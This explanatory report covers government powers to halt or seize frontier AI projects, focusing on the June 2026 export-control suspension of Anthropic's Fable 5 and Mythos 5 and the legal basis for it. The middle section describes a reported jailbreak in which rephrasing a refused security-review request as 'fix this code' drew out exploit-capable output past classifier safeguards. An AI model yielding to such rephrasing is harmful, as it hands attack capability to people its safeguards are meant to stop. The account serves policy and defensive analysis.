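# When a Government Should Halt or Take Over a Dangerous AI Project

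## What it means for a state to stop or take over an AI project

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build such models, and governments have begun to work out what they could do if a model or its development looked dangerous. They could ask for test results, hold back a release, cut off users, take charge of the company or delete the model.

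A halt is a state order that stops the training, use or release of a model, for a fixed time or until further notice. In a takeover, the state gains control of a project's computers, staff, management or weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), with or without ownership. Nationalization is a takeover in which the state becomes the owner. Many writers use "nationalization" for much weaker measures, which causes a lot of confusion.

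The dangers differ a lot. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help an attacker break into a bank or a power grid. A model with expert knowledge of biology could guide an untrained person through parts of making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a model does something its operators did not intend and they fail to notice or stop it. Concentration of power means that a company or government with the best models escapes the checks that others place on it. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a voluntary accord that Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord mentions cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as models that hack into systems in unintended ways.

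Cyber and biological skills are dual-use, meaning they can serve protective or civilian ends as well as harmful or military ones. An engineer repairing a flaw needs the same help finding it as an attacker does, so a state that switches the model off takes that help away from both.

### What an AI project consists of

The most visible part is the computers. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on a large stock of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, writing as a former technical employee of a frontier lab, counts three or four such labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Google owns data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud suppliers. jhallard puts such labs' purchase commitments in the billions or tens of billions of dollars.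 The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud suppliers may become regulators of a sort, since the labs depend on them for training, serving customers and security monitoring.

The weights are what all that computing produces, and physically they are a set of files. Whoever has a copy and enough computers can run the model. The developer guards the weights, and working copies sit on the machines that serve customers, often a cloud supplier's. (With an open-weight model the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody holds them in any sense useful to a government.)

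Customers of the closed models never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to a running copy, which returns answers, so the developer can cut off all customers worldwide at once. The developer's employees also use running copies to write software and do research on the next model. This internal deployment can start before a model's public release and continue after public access ends.

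The company also has knowledge, some of it stored in files such as datasets, training routines, design details and test suites. jhallard thinks a rival could use seized chips at once but would have more trouble with methods that engineers had tailored to another lab's design. The rest of the knowledge is in people's heads. jhallard argues that no settled recipe for a frontier model exists, and that the judgement of a handful of researchers decides which lab is ahead. The example given is Meta, which hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up with the top American labs in early 2026. That is one case, and Meta may have had other troubles. The legal point is solid enough, though. A state can seize chips and copy files, while a researcher in California can leave to work for a competitor because non-compete agreements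 are not binding there.

All these companies are private in the sense that no state owns them. Anthropic does have public shareholders, because it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### The options in order of force

A state can act on any of these parts, more or less forcefully.

| Measure | What passes to the state | Undoing it |
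|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Test results, incident reports, the location of large computing clusters | The duty can end, but officials keep what they learned |
| Delayed release | The say over a release date | Happens by itself when the period runs out |
| Restricted access | The say over who may use the running copies | Quick: the developer switches access back on |
| Suspended training | The say over whether a run starts or continues | The run can resume from a saved state; the lost time is gone |
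| Custody of the weights | A copy, or every copy | Easy to order and hard to verify, since a copy leaves no gap |
| Operation under state direction | Decisions about what the staff build, and for whom | Simple on paper; staff who left may not return |
| Ownership | Shares, and with a voting majority the choice of management | By resale, at whatever the company is then worth |
| Destruction | Nothing | Impossible once no copy survives; the developer must train again |

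The United States has already demanded information from AI companies. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required those training large models to share safety-test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this as the only binding federal rule specifically on frontier development. Trump has since revoked it. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force he created in October 2026, has reportedly taken up a narrower version. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists among the task force's topics a legal duty for laboratories to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards.

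Federal review before release is voluntary. Under an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. An earlier version had a 90-day window. According to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, Trump dropped it hours before the signing, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to argue that it would slow American labs in their competition with China.

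Restricting access is more disruptive because people are already using the product. One way to do this is through an export control, a rule requiring a government licence to provide a technology to foreign countries or persons. Such an order took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days in June 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts emergency export controls among the government's "blunt tools".

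An order to suspend training applies to a model that does not exist yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to be able to block training runs, internal use and releases when the risk is unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic had just delayed a training run voluntarily, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A government could also achieve nearly the same result without forbidding anything. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that if a state project bought up the computers needed for frontier training, private companies would in practice be banned from it but would remain privately owned.

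Taking custody of a model's weights may be enough to keep the model from thieves, but it is a weaker way to acquire the model's capability. jhallard imagines the Pentagon obtaining Anthropic's newest model and finding that it refuses certain requests, because the refusals are in the weights. Removing them requires further training, which requires the company's staff. jhallard also expects a model acquired this way to fall behind the frontier within about three months.

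Under state direction, a company keeps its name and shareholders, but officials decide what it works on. A government can do this through priority contracts, board seats or control over chip deliveries. China may hardly need anything stronger. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to use tighter licensing, control of computing power and administrative instructions first, and to reserve formal expropriation for a firm that had become both central and unmanageable.

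Ownership can give a government less control than any of these measures. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI firms, payable in stock, which could give the government much more control. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalization has already begun, counting subsidies, procurement and national-security vetoes along with equity. The Cairo Review similarly writes of "soft nationalization." Both describe a real trend, but the term "nationalization" obscures the important distinction between ownership and control. A government with a licensing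 rule can stop a release without owning any shares, while one with 5 percent of the shares and no vote cannot, as a shareholder, stop anything.

Destruction means deleting the weights or wrecking the computers. Deletion works only if it reaches every copy, including backups and any copies spies stole earlier. Even then, the developers still have their methods, and with enough chips they can produce a similar model for the cost of another training run.

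### Which steps a state can take back

A stronger measure can be easier to reverse than a weaker one. A company can switch a model back on in a day, but officials who have read a description of a new attack technique will still know it. A takeover can be legally reversed at any stage short of destruction, because a court or a later government can return the files and sell the shares, though whether it can be reversed in practice depends on the staff.

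jhallard works through an invented case in which the government forces a lab to strip the refusals out of its model. The lab complies, at half the usual speed. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and the teams around them need reorganising. Investors start to price in the risk of seizure, the lab struggles to pay for the computers it has promised to buy, and the state steps in with loan guarantees and takes board seats in exchange. At the end the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

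Nobody has tested this, and someone who worked in such a lab may be inclined to think its staff are irreplaceable. jhallard also raises the main counter-argument, which is that a takeover may do less damage the longer the state waits. The labs are trying hard to automate their own research, and a lab that depends on 15 executives is far easier to hold than one that depends on 200 researchers.

When the researchers leave, a government that wants the AI capability loses it. The problem is worse for a government that wants to end the danger, because the researchers take what they know to a competitor, possibly in another country.

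### Danger, stopping and control

Whether an AI project is dangerous, whether it should stop, and who should control it if it continues are separate questions. People often answer one and assume they have answered all three.

Whether a project is dangerous is mostly a factual question about what the model can do, who can use it, and which safeguards are in place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their models. He runs one of the companies developing these models, so he has an interest in that view, but its logic does not depend on who argues it. A developer may be able to make a dangerous project safe, so a finding of danger does not by itself show that the project should end.

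Whether to stop depends on what happens afterwards, including what everyone else does. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, says the government will not simply take the companies' word on safety and is considering how to verify it independently. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he also opposes a broad slowdown, because adversaries would carry on. Amodei, by contrast, calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, but he also rejects stopping development altogether because he believes authoritarian states must not get there first. Foreign competition is a serious argument against an American pause across the whole industry, but a much weaker one against halting one model with one known fault, since a rival abroad gains little from a few weeks of repairs.

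Who should control an AI project is a separate question from how dangerous the project is, but arguments for a state takeover can confuse the two. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that oligarchs must not hold it. Even if that is right, a change of owner would not in itself make AI less dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which considers a single state-run project, warns that a careless one could harm national security more than the private companies do now. Other states might also fear that a national project would turn its AI against them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this fear in arguing for a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of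 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any such state control and observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for it.

Some arguments for state control are about power rather than accidents or misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that centralizing development may be crucial for governments to keep their monopoly on violence, an argument that would hold even if the model behaved perfectly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was also about control, and neither side was asking for the model to be shut down. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful use.

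Anthropic judged the model Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. A company that does this has conceded that somebody should restrict access, but who should do so is still open. The Cairo Review infers more than this when it argues that such a company has conceded the central premise behind state control.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

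Before 2026, this was discussed mostly by AI safety researchers, in classified policy meetings and in speculative scenarios. Then a developer withheld a model as too dangerous to sell freely, a government department fought a developer over the terms of military use, and another department took models off the market. In March, Altman said he had long thought it might be better for a government to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. By October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and another vice chair of the task force, was vowing to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, The Information reported in *Pentagon’s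 Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

The companies' side of the bargain has become more definite, but the government's has not. On 3 December the signatories of the September accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in October that the executive can declare a model unfit for release without set criteria, published reasons or any route of appeal.

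## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls the order the US government's first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

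### One model with two sets of safeguards

The selected organisations that had received Claude Mythos Preview in April were part of Project Glasswing, a programme that gave them time to strengthen their cyber defences. On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards.

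The most important safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks like harmful hacking. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic set them to block many that were probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

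A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that makes a model do things its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak gets past the safeguards for one behaviour, while a universal one gets past them for a whole class of behaviours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find some eventually.

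Anthropic's own claims supported the government's worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was on sale worldwide, and anyone who fully bypassed its safeguards would have that capability.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials with a report on how its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, even though it is a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Nolan cites an unnamed source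 who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, while Amazon would say only that governments often consult it on security.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass Amazon had found was narrow. According to Politico, Bessent told him in one of those calls that he was making a bad decision.

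Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company, until further notice, to have a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why he was applying them to these two models. By about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call, users had lost access to Fable 5.

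### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

On paper, American citizens could have kept using both models. But US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export too (a "deemed export"), and Lutnick's letter expressly included this. The order therefore covered a customer in Berlin, an Indian engineer working in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. It cut off everyone and left its other models running. (Whether access to a model on an American server counts as an export at all is an unsettled question, as Harvard Law Review points out, and a customer went to court over the order on 23 June.)

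In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) remarks in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, since a company that cuts off every customer gets more people to protest on its behalf. But if the company's account of the 1 p.m. call is right, officials had asked for a total shutdown four hours before they sent the letter that indirectly led to one.

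### What the jailbreak unlocked

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Officials said that Amazon and the five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, Mythos 5. By their account, any Fable 5 customer who knew the workaround could use those abilities.

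Much of the government's complaint was about how Anthropic behaved. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for Trump's executive order of 2 June. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that he had refused, and that they had imposed the controls reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". One official said Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that it had never refused to fix anything.

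The two sides may disagree less about the facts than they seem to. A company could decline to withdraw its product because it thinks a finding is trivial, and still truthfully say that it never refused to fix a flaw. Sacks also rejected any link to the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic.

Semafor reported a more serious allegation, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor could not say what evidence the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. So far, the allegation rests on unnamed sources.

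Anthropic replied on the day of the order that it had seen only a small number of minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. By 30 June it had run comparisons and reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact its first statement had left out. It said every model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

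The best description of the experiment comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's paper, and she says it is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". It took them several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

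Moussouris calls this ordinary defensive work. But a script can test a repair by attempting the attack, and someone else could use that script as an exploit. After the models returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which classes repairing simple flaws as benign and developing exploits as high-risk. By that list, at least one of Amazon's results looks high-risk, even if a much cheaper model could have produced it.

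Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. But officials also feared that the same phrasing would draw out harder flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and the comparison provides little evidence about that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability of that kind, while officials said it exposed all of it. To settle this, someone would have to try the technique on much harder code and publish the results.

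Outsiders could check very little of this. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, having already reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it. Amazon declined to discuss its findings. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and said the colleagues who joined her open letter against the order had not. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that security professionals valued the tool, but not evidence about the jailbreak. Nearly all the technical claims on the government's side came from anonymous officials. In late July, Rasser still considered the technical details unclear, and also whether any third party had validated them.

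### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks went on for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He attached a list of approved organisations and dropped the licence requirement for them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The model with fewer safeguards thus returned first, which makes sense because its users were known and it is much easier to check which organisation holds an account than to check each user's nationality.

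Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and address security problems, help write standards for later models, and report malicious use to officials.

Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will work alongside them. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

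The technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Her first prediction seems to have been wrong, at least for this technique, and the second right. Anthropic concedes that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about restrictions on coding tasks and basic biology questions being blocked.

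The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's paraphrase. If CAISI does think this of the old safeguards, its view is awkward for the department, which had just ordered the model off the market. In his letter ending the controls, Lutnick said that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) quotes this phrase, which doesn't indicate what the evaluation found.

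Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would presumably count as informational. A shared scale would have helped everyone in June, but this one measures severity in the way that most favours Anthropic's side of the argument.

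Nobody involved has given a convincing estimate of what the suspension cost. For customers who came back to Fable 5, subscriptions covered it for up to half of their weekly usage limit until 7 July, which Anthropic later extended to 12 July. After that, they would pay for it separately. Bove points to a longer-lasting worry for investors, which is that the government could switch the company's models off again whenever it saw fit. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

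The order may have done more damage to foreign trust in American suppliers. It treated an ally's hospital the same way as an adversary's intelligence service. The British MP Al Carns responded that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe reacted by comparing AI to electricity and warning that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

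### GPT-5.6 and the informal version of the same power

While the Anthropic models were still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before the Anthropic shutdown.

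OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 organisations, which it did not name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but CNA quotes him as saying, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

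CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. The public release came on 9 July, after what Quartz (2026) called the administration's approval. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Trump's June order does rule out mandatory licensing. But a week earlier Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

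The official's statement is hard to take at face value because the request came less than two weeks after another department had shown what it could do to a company that refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was more candid at a House hearing in July, where he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI might well have cooperated anyway. The informal route was gentler on its customers, since it delayed a product by about two weeks and took away nothing they were already using.

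### Speed, proportion and explanation

The government could move this fast because one official could act by letter. Kessler told the House committee that no review across government departments had taken place and that none was needed. A letter of this type does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review applications for export licences. Asked about the reported warning from Jassy, he said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, a function he attributed to CAISI. This is hard to reconcile with the timetable, because Amazon called on Thursday night and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, leaving less than a day to evaluate the finding. If Kessler meant an evaluation from before the launch, it had apparently raised no concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified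 the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

The decision to include Mythos 5 is the hardest part of the order to defend as proportionate. A Glasswing partner using Mythos 5 already had the abilities that the jailbreak supposedly unlocked, so cutting that partner off did nothing about the reported flaw. Perhaps the government wanted no foreigner to have those abilities at all, but that reason would have applied equally on 9 June. A list of approved organisations, like the one Lutnick issued two weeks later, would have let American defenders keep working. The government does say that it asked for a voluntary fix first, which counts in its favour. If the bypass had been as bad as officials believed, leaving Fable 5 on public sale over a weekend of negotiations would also have been a serious risk.

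The reasons for the order remained private. On 18 June four members of the House, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what factual basis he had for finding an unacceptable risk, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond, and what would have to change for him to lift the order. A month later Kessler was still answering questions of this kind in general terms. Without the answers, another developer could not tell from the June order what to fix before its own launch.

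Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the bypass, so there is no way to tell whether the 18-day suspension prevented any harm. A July without incidents would not prove that the order was unnecessary, because Fable 5 came back with a different classifier. The order did not stop training. Anthropic kept its weights and computers, and spent part of the suspension training the classifier that got Fable 5 back on the market.

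## Legal powers to stop a model or a training run

Congress had never passed a law on halting an AI model when Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June. He used an export law, and lawyers have argued since about whether it applies. American presidents also have emergency economic powers, and the European Union has a rule written for AI models. Most of these powers apply only once a model has customers, so a training run inside a private company is much harder to stop lawfully.

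### American export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends dual-use goods, software or technology abroad. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) explains that weapons and nuclear materials have separate controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules. It can add an item to a public list, which is slow, or privately inform a company that it needs a licence, in which case the requirement applies immediately.

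In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the Biden-era rule that had put model weights on the public list, so they were on it only briefly. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly used private letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it published a broader restriction. The letter to Anthropic was much broader than those, but it did not cover permanent residents of the United States, who could lawfully have kept using the models.

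Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits well. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick identified no such use and restricted people from every country. Section 4817 of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, these controls apply to technology that several departments have first identified together, through a process that includes public comment.

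Four House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), to ask whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. Kessler later told Congress that such letters need no review across departments. That may be right in general, but it doesn't address the requirement in § 4817, which Lutnick had chosen to cite.

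### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include shipments and transmissions out of the United States. Under its deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code "(but not object code)" to a foreign person inside the country is also an export. Source code is what programmers write, and object code is what the machine runs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" it, or when someone shares it with a foreign person in speech or writing.

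Fable 5 customers receive answers but never the weights. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, and the best evidence for that view is the bureau's past practice. The bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But an engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may well be easier, but it does weaken Commerce's argument.

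Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's authority at least plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considers a control on the weights the best legal fit. Such a control would hardly affect customers, but it would restrict Anthropic's foreign engineers, possibly including some of those needed to repair the safeguards.

A control on a model's outputs would affect customers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. On this reading, an answer containing attack code may be controlled technology, and it leaves the country when the user is abroad.

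This seems to be the government's best argument, though it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He restricted the models themselves, without saying which controlled items their answers might help someone build. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would also require showing that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient. The legal question therefore depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides already disagreed about.

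The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless states the government's case more broadly in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as frontier models. That is a fair account of their purpose, but it doesn't settle whether a remote user receives any technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it, though they may only have wanted to clarify the law.

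Commerce did have an option that didn't depend on the word "export". Section 744.6 of the regulations restricts what Americans do as well as what they send, and it requires a licence to support military-intelligence work in certain countries even when no controlled item moves. An order under that section could probably have stopped Anthropic from serving some users in China or Russia, but the section would not have justified cutting off a hospital in Berlin.

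If Commerce's broad reading is right, it affects other companies too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns employers that deemed exports could occur in their own offices. For example, a foreign employee might unknowingly use a sales or coding tool that passes prompts to a controlled model.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

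Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside. Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under the export act, the emergency economic powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

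The government restored access a week later and Legion dropped the case, so the suit produced no ruling on whether using a hosted model is an export. Legion's law firm confirmed the dismissal on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Legion might have lost without getting an answer to that question. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to consult the public and lets people challenge agency decisions in court, but § 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from both provisions. ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under an earlier export law with a similar exemption as "final and unreviewable". A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the statute, but judges rarely accept the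 second argument.

### Emergency economic powers

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then prohibit, with immediate effect, dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury already uses IEEPA to forbid supplying some cloud services to Russia, so a model running on an American server is less of a problem under IEEPA than under export law.

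But the Berman Amendment exempts information and informational materials from IEEPA. Two federal courts relied on it in 2020 to block Donald Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its outputs are also informational materials. That is uncertain, because the Treasury's rules protect material that already exists when the transaction takes place, and a model generates its answer only after the customer asks. The model's weights exist beforehand, but customers never receive them.

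The U.S. government itself relied on this exemption when two human-rights advocates sued over sanctions that forbade Americans to provide "services" to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) used the exemption to argue that the advocates had not shown that the sanctions restricted their activities at all. An AI company could cite that argument against the government.

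The IEEPA exemption also limits part of the export law, because § 4817, which Lutnick cited, forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology controls on anything that IEEPA's exemptions cover. A developer could therefore raise the exemption against an order under § 4817, though it would help less against an order that relied only on the military-intelligence rule. Harvard Law Review, by contrast, treats the exemption as a limit that IEEPA has and the export rules lack.

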